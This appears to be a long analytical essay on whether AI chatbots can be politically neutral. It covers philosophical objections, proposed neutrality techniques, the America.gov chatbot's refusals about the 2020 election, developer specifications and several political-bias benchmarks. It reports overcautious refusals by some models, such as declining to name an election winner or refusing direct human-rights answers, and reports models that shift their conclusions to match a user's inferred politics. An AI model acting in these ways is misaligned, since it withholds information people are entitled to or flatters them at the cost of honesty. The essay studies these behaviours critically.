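*The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) describes a deeper problem that the philosopher Joseph Raz raised in *The Morality of Freedom*. For Raz, being neutral means helping or hindering both sides of a contest equally, and doing so because the effect is equal. He borrowed an example in which two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. If the father stays out of it, he is neutral, but the older and stronger child wins, and the younger one will hardly think the father has been fair.

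Raz also doubted that anyone can say which act is neutral. During a war between Ethiopia and Somalia, Uruguay traded with neither. If it had begun selling one of them useful goods that were scarce there, most people would have said it had taken sides. But if refusing to sell counts as a hindrance, refusing wasn't neutral either. Which act is neutral depends on the baseline, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that both countries had reasonable expectations about who would supply them, which set the baseline. Iwasa objects that reasonable expectations vary with people's assumptions. Sadurski's reply is even less useful for chatbots, since the parties share no such expectations about political answers.

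Yet Raz also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa reads him as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, which seems to conflict with this. The two claims are compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only after people have settled on a baseline. They can then say that one answer strays further from the baseline than another, even though reason alone didn't determine the baseline. One way to choose it, based on the reciprocity argument, is to pick a baseline that each party would accept from the other.

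In Iwasa's numerical example, one person wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, so 1 unit is equally far from what each wants. If a third person wants 1 unit, no amount is equally far from what all three want. The state could supply 1,000 units, which is proportionally about equally far from what each person wants, but nobody wants that much. A chatbot that refuses every political question is neutral in much the same way.

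Two parties can agree on a rule without finding the exact midpoint. In the earlier example with squared losses, the parties' favourite policies were at −1 and 1. If each has an even chance of power and the winner tilts the model all the way to its favourite policy, each loses 2 on average. Under a fixed rule at point *x*, they lose (1 + *x*)² and (1 − *x*)². Both losses are below 2 as long as *x* is within about 0.41 of the centre, so both parties would accept a rule that was noticeably off-centre. If their losses grow only in proportion to distance, the exact centre is the only fixed rule that is as good for both as taking turns, and it leaves neither better off.

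Some philosophers would reject neutrality even if it were possible. In *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Wall describes Raz's perfectionism, the view that a state has a duty to promote its people's good. A government that claims this duty over AI models passes it on to a successor with a different idea of the good. A perfectionist can consistently answer that the successor would be wrong, but that gives no protection from the successor, who will think the same of the perfectionist.

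### Approximating neutrality in AI models

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) applies similar arguments to language models. It argues that neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance, that the political centre is a position like any other, and that a model that stays silent helps whichever side is already stronger. It also describes technical obstacles. Models absorb people's opinions in training, and because they choose their words partly at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

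Later research supports the technical argument. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. Across ten models and 37 languages, perplexity was higher for texts from far-right and nationalist parties than for texts from social-democratic parties. The scores before and after instruction tuning were highly correlated, which suggests that the difference comes from pretraining. But perplexity isn't a political opinion, and a model could assign a low probability to a party's prose and still summarise its policies fairly. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the language a user writes in also affects where a model's supposedly neutral text falls between the model's own versions of the two sides of a topic.

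Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality and propose eight techniques for doing so. They judged each one on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control it gives users.

| Level | Technique | What happens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Single answer | Avoidance | The model says something related but doesn't answer | Clarity, user control |
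| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Single answer | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its slant | Safety, fairness |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and both sides alike | User control |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
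| Whole system | System transparency | The developer documents the model's slant | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | People choose among models with different slants | Safety, clarity |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. Uniform neutrality is rated best, with only one drawback, and is also the closest to a rule that rivals could accept from each other. But it doesn't guarantee good answers, since a model could be equally evasive about both parties.

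Fisher and colleagues also tested which of the four single-answer techniques ten models used. Developers have since replaced all ten. On ordinary political questions, nine models gave several viewpoints more than 90% of the time. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 69% of the time and took a side without labelling it 21% of the time. The researchers also asked about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they wanted direct answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 65% of these questions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 8% directly and gave several viewpoints on 69%, while R1 gave several viewpoints on 77%.

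The figures are rough because GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and a check by two people of 15 answers per question type found 75% agreement. But the differences on human rights are large, and they suggest that a model that strongly tends to balance opinions may also do so on questions its developer considers settled.

### When balance misinforms

Critics who put truth first object most to presenting both sides of settled questions. AI Magazine (2025) argued that when Meta presents "both sides" of conversion therapy, it treats a settled medical question as a live debate and so replaces one bias with another. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of giving weak views equal standing, yet their sample flowchart for choosing a technique classes climate change and conspiracy theories as "contested or debated facts". For good-faith questions about such topics, the flowchart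 calls for presenting all reasonable viewpoints when a balanced overview is feasible.

If a fact counts as contested whenever the parties disagree about it, either party can make it contested by denying it. Suppose a finding hurts a party less when models balance it with a denial than when they state it plainly. If models must give balance wherever the parties disagree, that party benefits from denying the finding. Both parties would have a reason to deny whatever embarrassed them, and models would become less informative about exactly the facts that voters need.

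The result of the 2020 presidential election became a partisan question in this way. Joe Biden won, but Donald Trump has falsely claimed victory ever since. On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration launched America.gov, a chatbot for government services that runs on Gemini and Grok. When users asked that day about fraud in 2020, the chatbot answered that federal assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, posted the chatbot's statement that Biden had won and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

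The next morning the chatbot told the Axios reporter Avery Lotz that it didn't provide "political commentary, including election results", and it declined to say where Barack Obama was born. A colleague in Arkansas was still told that Biden had won, and by the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, she was getting that answer again too. The cause could have been innocent, Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that the question might be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so that its response varies by chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle the question differently. Chowdhury agreed that it could be chance but said the chatbot's restrictions might also be pushing its answers towards what the president or his party wants. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the government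 had not explained the restrictions and the chatbot wouldn't reveal its instructions.

A ban on political commentary sounds neutral and could apply equally to both parties, but still favor one of them, because refusing to name the winner of an election helps the side that denies the result. A Republican president whose victory Democrats disputed would not want a Democratic government's chatbot to treat the result as "political commentary".

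### Agreeing on procedures for settling facts

A defender of reciprocity can extend the earlier idea of agreeing on a standard of evidence in advance. For each kind of fact, the parties would choose a procedure they would want when out of power. This could be the certified count for an election or the consumer price index for inflation. America.gov followed this method even on the day of the refusals. When users asked about Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, it answered that the official index didn't support the claim.

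This works when a procedure has left a public record that the party in power can't easily change. Vaccines are a harder test. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, used to have a page stating that studies had found "no link" between childhood vaccines and autism. In November 2025, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary, the agency rewrote the page and added false information, according to *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025), published by the liberal outlet National Memo. Trump later ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

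If a rule had told models to follow official sources, their answers about vaccines would have changed after an election, with no new evidence. America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources", and Gounder, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, pointed out that its health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reported that many pediatricians have stopped sending families to the CDC for trustworthy information, and that some are writing their own.

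So the parties would need procedures that no single officeholder can rewrite. A model could compare the findings of several medical bodies, including foreign ones. When an agency changes its guidance, the model could describe both versions and indicate whether the evidence had changed. Courts can also protect a procedure. A federal court blocked Kennedy's chosen appointees from a vaccine advisory panel, and the administration was appealing in October 2026, according to a news item listed by the campaign site Viral Truths.

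Each side has some reason to want models that can contradict officials when the other side runs the health department. On the day America.gov launched, Kennedy said that AI could "free us from medical tyranny" and that officials who tell people to defer to experts would never again dominate them. His opponents now want models that don't defer to him.

Political rivals may still disagree about which bodies are independent, and a party that sees every medical association as an enemy won't accept any of them. Developers then have to decide what the evidence supports. Here the critics who put truth first have the better argument, because a wrong answer about a vaccine can harm a child whatever the parents' politics.

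### Strong and weak neutrality

The impossibility arguments defeat strong neutrality, in which a model favours nobody by a standard that nobody had to choose. They count much less against weak neutrality, in which a model meets a standard people have chosen for a particular purpose. Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein (2024) draw essentially this contrast in *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models*, arguing that a general-purpose model has no neutral baseline but that people can often find a workable one for a specific application.

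They compare chatbots with older technologies to argue that a chatbot's goals "must be chosen, not found". An internet provider's network has a natural baseline, which is to treat all data packets alike. A search engine has no such baseline because its job is to rank pages, and a chatbot has even more freedom because it composes its answers. Deleting the system prompt doesn't make a chatbot neutral. If a model without instructions about diversity draws almost every doctor as a white man, that reflects its developer's choice of training data.

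A narrower task makes the choice easier. Grimmelmann and colleagues give the example of a history tutor that draws racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which plainly fails at teaching history. Both parties could also agree on what a tax-filing chatbot should do. But many political questions come up in general conversation, where a chatbot has no such obvious purpose.

Weak neutrality also depends on who has to accept the standard. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, describes Anthropic's constitution as a form of Rawls's political liberalism, because it asks Claude to present balanced perspectives on contested questions. He notes that Anthropic, where he now works, admits its framework is "not fully neutral", and he suggests that Chinese or Saudi users might ask why Claude protects democratic institutions. That objection matters for a company selling worldwide, but two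 American parties could accept a standard that the Saudi government rejects.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines weak neutrality by how far people on each side approve of an answer, which suits the reciprocity argument. In a large survey, replacing an answer written for one side with a balanced one lowered approval by less than 10%, even on very contentious issues. Average approval on either side rarely rose above 0.70, so the balanced answers were tolerable rather than popular. Approval also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both sides may like a false answer.

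### Models with open leanings

Some critics would replace neutrality with a market of models with different, openly declared politics, as Ball proposes. Fisher and colleagues trace the idea to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued that good ideas win through competition. People could then consult several models or choose one they trust, as they do with newspapers.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that people might choose models that confirm what they already believe, making polarisation worse. Being open about a model's leaning may not protect users much either. In two experiments reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people discussed political headlines with chatbots that had a set ideology. The conversations changed their trust in both true and false headlines, whether or not the chatbot shared their politics.

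A varied market would lower the stakes, because no single political tilt would reach everyone, but it wouldn't necessarily make rivals more willing to hold back. In the repeated game, restraint depended on the ratio of the loss to the gain, and halving both leaves that ratio unchanged. Governments could also still blacklist a company or cancel its contracts. A market of partisan models therefore needs a reciprocal promise that whoever governs won't punish companies for their models' politics.

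### Settings that users choose

A single model could instead let each user choose its political perspective. This would take the decision away from the developer and the government, at least for people who use the setting. Grimmelmann and colleagues are cautious about this approach because users' wishes are hard to know and can conflict. Some people want answers from their own point of view, while others want a range of views and would see the first group as trapped in a bubble.

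The evidence on what people want is mixed. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their views. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on AI and media bias, reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers on politics.

Whoever writes the menu of settings must still decide whether it includes a libertarian or socialist option, how to describe each option, and whether any option may deny that Biden won in 2020. They must also set the default, which matters a great deal if most people never change it. A party that wouldn't trust its rival to write a model's answers has little reason to trust it with the menu. But settings could narrow the dispute if both parties agreed on a neutral default and kept factual answers the same under every option.

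### Disclosure

Developers could also disclose their models' political leanings. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that shows a model's leanings on economic and social questions and where they might come from, with separate versions for different countries and languages. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) rejects full neutrality in training data because giving every opinion equal room could mean including defences of Nazism. It recommends that developers document their data so that auditors can trace a model's behaviour.

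Knowledge may help users resist biased models somewhat. The Hoover Institution described an experiment by Fisher in which about 300 people talked to three models without being told whether any was biased. Slanted models changed the minds of both Democrats and Republicans on some issues, but people who knew or cared more about how language models work seemed less likely to change theirs. The experiment didn't test whether labeling biased models helps, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that such models can still sway users who know about the bias.

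A government that controls the labels gains another means of political influence. Fisher and colleagues imagine a label that rates how much a model supports the current leader. They suggest that civil society groups could write the labels instead, although these groups have little money and usually can't compel companies to cooperate. Labels are easier to share than models because both parties could sponsor their own testers and publish rival labels for the same model. Reliable labels would make hidden political bias easier to detect, which would strengthen a bargain between rivals but not replace it.

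### Public input

A developer could ask the public to help write its value specification. Fisher and colleagues discuss letting many people choose the answers they prefer and training the model on those choices, but warn that this can favour the majority.

Suppose 60% of voters belong to one party and 40% to the other. A slanted answer gets 95% approval in the first party and 20% in the second, while a balanced answer gets 65% and 60%. Overall, 65% of people approve of the slanted answer and 63% of the balanced one, so a simple vote would select the slanted answer. A rule that chose the answer with the highest approval in the less satisfied party would select the balanced one, by 60% to 20%.

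The outcome depends on who designs the vote, because the organiser chooses the participants, words the questions and decides whether to count individuals or parties. If the developer can ignore the result, the vote may only make the developer's own choice look democratic. Counting approval separately in each party builds reciprocity into the vote, but both parties would first have to accept that rule, and the larger one would give up an advantage by doing so.

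## Can neutrality be written down and measured in a way both sides accept?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each written down how their models should handle political questions, and a Democrat and a Republican could probably both accept any of the three texts. Establishing whether a model follows its developer's text is harder. Between November 2025 and June 2026, testers variously found versions of Grok to be almost perfectly even-handed, left-leaning or right-leaning. These findings can all be correct, because the testers gave Grok different tasks.

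### What the developers have written

Anthropic wrote in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should avoid loaded terms, and should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a view, Claude should usually give one that the view's supporters would recognise. Anthropic trains for this partly by rewarding answers that fit written character traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Businesses that build products on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values instead.

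In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on every side and holds back personal views, but it asks Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It also mentions veils of ignorance and the golden rule as ideas that can help Claude treat people with different values fairly. The veil of ignorance is close to the first version of the reciprocity argument, but here it is meant to guide the model's conduct, while the reciprocity argument is addressed to whoever controls the model.

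OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 had political instructions under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Two of the others bear directly on politics. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

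OpenAI has added several pages on how a model should use what it knows about a user from earlier conversations and stored memories. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting to the user without overgeneralising, and working the information in silently or naturally where possible. This is sensible for recipes, but a model that silently adjusts to a user's politics may give Democrats and Republicans different answers without either group knowing.

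xAI has published Grok's system prompt. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, quote a passage about subjective political questions where the user tries to force a certain format or a partisan response. Grok may ignore the restriction and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Read without the company's name on it, this is a neutral rule. But readers who remember Musk's wish for an "anti-woke" chatbot may expect "truth-seeking" to mean something else.

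None of the three companies gives reciprocity as its reason. Anthropic argues that a model which is more persuasive for one side fails to respect its users' independence. OpenAI has cited human autonomy and intellectual freedom. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it also opposed AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". That is closer to a concern about who will control AI next, but OpenAI used it to argue for wide access to AI. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave a more commercial aim, protecting the company from legal and reputational harm.

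A developer isn't one of the two parties taking turns in office, so it doesn't particularly need the reciprocity argument. But a company that is neutral only to protect itself may give in to whichever government is in power, as in the earlier example of competing penalties.

OpenAI has some evidence on whether the public would accept such rules. It asked people to compare possible answers and reported that their preferences matched those of a model applying the Model Spec about 80% of the time, with high agreement on objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People can evidently approve of objectivity in general and still dispute what it requires of a particular political answer. Anyone who writes a test has to settle that question for the answers it covers.

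### Matching requests from opposed sides

Anthropic's test measures even-handedness, which means answering matching requests from opposed sides with equal quality and engagement. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of work, such as a persuasive essay, a funny story or a review of the research, but from opposite political perspectives. The model answers both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two answers together.

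The grader checks whether both sides get similar depth, effort and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader separately records whether the model acknowledges counterarguments and whether it refuses the request.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The models differed more in how often they mentioned opposing arguments, which Opus 4.1 did in 46% of answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35% and Grok 4 in 34%. Refusals were rare. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

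Anthropic used its own model to grade its own models, which invites suspicion, so it repeated part of the work with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because two graders that each passed nine pairs in ten at random would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The two graders' overall scores for the models were also strongly correlated, at 0.86.

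Where the graders disagreed, they seem to have applied different standards of fairness. In the 250-prompt sample covered in the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer only called the issue complex and didn't do the task. It also passed some pairs in which both answers did the task but one argued its case better. Claude failed such pairs. Two parties could disagree in the same way, each preferring the grader that excused its own side's model.

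The small differences at the top of the ranking mean little. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and Claude's prompt included instructions to behave the way Anthropic wanted. The test also covers mostly American politics, gives every topic equal weight, and examines a single answer to a single short prompt. But Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions, so a sceptic can rerun the test with another grader.

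### Loaded questions

OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Its staff chose 100 topics and wrote five questions on each, with wording that ranged from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, the question at the liberal extreme is why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the one at the conservative extreme is why the country doesn't use the military when it "is being invaded".

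GPT-5, in its slower reasoning mode, then graded each answer from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's point of view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

The worst bias scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones. The example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

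OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure can mislead because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

OpenAI's test can detect when a model offers its own opinion though nobody asked for one, which Anthropic's test would miss. But OpenAI defined the faults, supplied the models and the grader, and graded against its own Model Spec. A party that distrusts OpenAI has little reason to accept the result.

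### Judgments from users of both parties

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford asked 10,007 Americans to judge which way AI models' political answers leaned. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed participants pairs of answers without naming the models. The participants made 180,126 judgments.

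*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that users perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about the direction of the slant. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Users perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. Both Democrats and Republicans rated xAI's models second only to OpenAI's in left-leaning slant.

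Democrats' reports that AI leans their way are the best evidence so far that rivals could agree on a measurement. Democrats had no partisan motive to report this lean, and most of them didn't need an expert to point it out. Their reports also lend some support to the conservative claim that leaving models alone preserves a lean, although they don't show whether anyone intended it.

When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, users saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The instruction was only a short prompt, so a developer could remove at least some of the perceived slant without retraining a model.

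Perceived neutrality is different from accuracy, and Hall told Harrison that people may perceive even a plain statement of fact as biased. Westwood and colleagues chose mostly questions on which people weigh values differently, such as whether to keep the death penalty, and they warn that perception is only one of several standards a company might use. Hall also said that surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly, and that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately enough to replace the surveys.

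The Washington Post found a cheaper way to use the same questions in June 2026. As Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains, the newspaper asked six models to answer each question in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both. The Post then asked every question five times and had an AI model classify the answers, to check that the results were stable. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these figures:

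| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude in the other 57%. GPT-5.5 gave one exclusively right-leaning answer. Arya comes from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises the model's "conservative principles". Arya still gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, so an owner who wants a conservative model evidently doesn't automatically get one.

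Google and OpenAI told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic replied that Claude usually has more room to give context. Anthropic's objection has some merit, because 30 words leave little space for two arguments, but Gemini fit both in almost every time under the same limit. The test also had only about 30 questions, so each answer is worth roughly three percentage points, and Claude and Grok differ by a single answer.

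A high score on this test isn't always desirable. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Many voters in both parties would prefer a model that offered none, even though it would score lower on that question.

### One pair of prompts, opposite results

Suppose a tester asks a model for a persuasive essay in favor of keeping the death penalty and, in a separate conversation, for one against it. The model writes four paragraphs each time, with equally good evidence, so it passes Anthropic's test on this pair of prompts.

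The tester then asks, "Should the United States keep or abolish the death penalty?" and allows 30 words. The model replies that the country should abolish it because courts sometimes convict innocent people. The Post's test counts this as an exclusively left-leaning answer, even though the same model was perfectly even-handed when people told it which side to argue.

Another model could do the reverse. It answers the direct question with one argument for each side, which the Post would count as balanced. But if it is then asked for the two essays, it writes four strong paragraphs against the death penalty and three weak bullet points in favour of it, so it fails Anthropic's test.

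A rival would worry about both kinds of failure. Someone drafting a speech wants the same help the other side gets, and an undecided person doesn't want to be nudged. If a rule covered only one of these, a party could still tilt the model through the other.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

A model may also treat people differently once it knows their politics. Timoneda tested this in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (September 2026), using scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. In the abortion conversations, each user gradually revealed a view over seven turns, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer, whatever the system had replied. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and identity, 7,500 in total.

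GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each reply took a position and scored it from 0 to 10, where 10 meant abortion should be legal in all cases. They agreed 94% of the time, and the main results held with either judge alone. A person who checked 700 of the replies came within one point of the AI judges on 78% of them.

| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Range of average positions across users | What changed with the user |
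|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 | Answered nearly everyone and moved towards each user's view |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers | Answered 35% of the time for strong conservatives, 3% for others |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 | Seldom answered, agreed with conservatives, gave liberals middling answers |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 | Seldom answered, but followed the user's view |
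| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 | Seldom answered, always on the liberal side |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | Refused everyone |

Timoneda counts an even summary of both sides as a refusal if the system doesn't give its own view, while the Post would count the same summary as a success. Claude's 92% refusal rate therefore isn't evidence that it declined to discuss abortion, and it isn't comparable to the 5% or less that Anthropic reported for its models.

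An average over all users can hide these differences. A model that scores 8 for liberals and 2 for conservatives has the same average, 5, as a model that refuses everybody, but the two parties would react very differently to those models. Each party wants to know whether its own supporters get the same treatment as their opponents, which is the role-reversal test applied to users.

Developers choose some of this adaptation. When the scripted users expressed views about pineapple on pizza, every system followed their preferences. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral stated the scientific consensus to everyone, while Gemma avoided answering sceptics about half the time. Grok's answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.8 on a scale where 10 meant full agreement with the consensus. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as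 exaggerated. Grok was the only system whose answers on gun control shifted with the user's views on abortion.

The abortion results for the systems that seldom answered are fragile. Claude's are based on 65 answers out of a possible 900, and under worst-case assumptions about the missing answers, Timoneda couldn't rule out that Claude moves away from users' views. He also tested the three commercial systems through their programming interfaces (APIs), which may lack the instructions and filters of the public apps. The apps might behave differently, since Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness.

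Timoneda also notes in his audit that neither the December 2025 Model Spec nor Anthropic's statement on even-handedness covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. OpenAI's newer advice on context makes such a rule more urgent. Both parties could accept a short rule that lets a user's known politics affect a model's tone and examples but not its conclusions or its willingness to answer.

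### Why Grok's results conflict

Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on a test that rewards models for doing what either side asks. Grok hardly ever refuses, and a model that will argue for anybody scores well regardless of the views it would express unprompted. Its score is therefore consistent with xAI's political aims, which the test wasn't designed to detect.

The perception study did examine what models say without instructions to take a side, and users of both parties thought xAI's models, which dated from early 2025 or before, leaned left. According to research that Timoneda cites, xAI promised greater neutrality in response to an audit that found a left-leaning bias, and by 2025, two years later, it had moved Grok's answers to the right on a fixed set of questions.

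A year after the perception study, Grok 4.3 still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones in the Post's test, but it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. One of them, on transgender rights, matched Musk's position. The Decoder suggests that xAI intervened on particular topics and otherwise left Grok's answers as they emerged from training on much the same data as other chatbots. That would explain the mixture, but nobody outside xAI can confirm it.

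Questions about the news gave different results in May 2026. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found problems with accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their answers about elections. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mostly right. A party that cared only about political lean would miss that Grok also made a factual error in nearly 52% of its election answers, compared with 36% for the four chatbots together.

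Role-play gives a different result again. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through 20 unfolding scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work. Three AI judges scored the values the models expressed on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

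Zero may be the wrong centre, however, because the judges gave a deliberately balanced answer a score of 15.5. Measured from 15.5, Grok is about 23 points to the right and Llama about 23 points to the left, while Claude is only 9 points to the left. A single control answer is a weak basis for moving the centre, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on where the judges place the centre.

xAI's own releases differ too. Timoneda had saved conversations about abortion with Grok 3 from February 2026, and compared them with those from Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed strongly with users on both sides. Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with liberals and still agreed with conservatives. If refusals count as 5 on the ten-point scale, the average moved only from 5.1 to 4.7, so a test that reported the average would have recorded almost no change. Some of these comparisons rest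 on a few dozen answers, and the change may not have been deliberate.

### Evidence that rivals could share

Paired requests are the best basis for a shared test, because the tester only has to swap the sides and compare the answers, and nobody has to decide where the political centre is. A party can check the method by imagining that it had asked for the opposing essay. Paired requests work badly on settled facts, where a model should refuse to argue one side as true, so the parties would first have to remove those questions through an agreed procedure like the one discussed earlier.

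The parties would also need to test the model with direct questions, to see whether it takes sides unprompted, and with scripted users of different political identities, to see whether it treats people unequally. Raters from both parties could then judge a sample of the answers. Sampling would keep the cost down, and using these raters would keep the final judgment from depending on a disputed AI grader.

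The number of questions in a test can affect whether it deters tilting. Deterrence in the earlier bargain required the share of real tilts that a test catches to exceed the share of honest models it wrongly flags by at least 0.61. Suppose each answer independently favors one side or the other, and the test flags a model when enough answers favor the same side.

| Questions | Answers leaning the same way needed for a flag | Balanced models wrongly flagged | Models leaning 60–40 caught | Models leaning 70–30 caught |
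|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10% | 29% | 73% |
| 100 | 60 | 6% | 54% | 99% |
| 400 | 220 | 5% | 98% | Over 99% |

With 30 questions, the gap is 0.63 for a strong tilt, which is barely enough to deter it, and about 0.2 for a mild one, which is far too small. With 400 questions, the gap is more than 0.9 for both. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs would be ample if the grader were reliable, but the Post's question set is too small for this purpose.

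Even a larger test can't distinguish a deliberate tilt from a lean that came from the training data. On the 2026 figures, any test that flagged a lean would flag GPT-5.5, and Republicans could treat the result as proof that the tilt was deliberate. The parties could avoid some false accusations by testing every major model on the day a new administration takes office and then checking for changes. Chance would affect both measurements, so the test would need even more questions. For the reasons given earlier, Republicans would probably want the existing lean corrected first.

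Developers can't run this test alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the standard, the questions and the main grader for their own products, and even if they chose honestly, a political rival would have to trust that they did. A government agency isn't independent either, because one of the parties controls it. University researchers are better placed to run the test. Timoneda estimates that an audit costs a modest amount, and Westwood and colleagues have already collected judgments from both parties, which largely agree.

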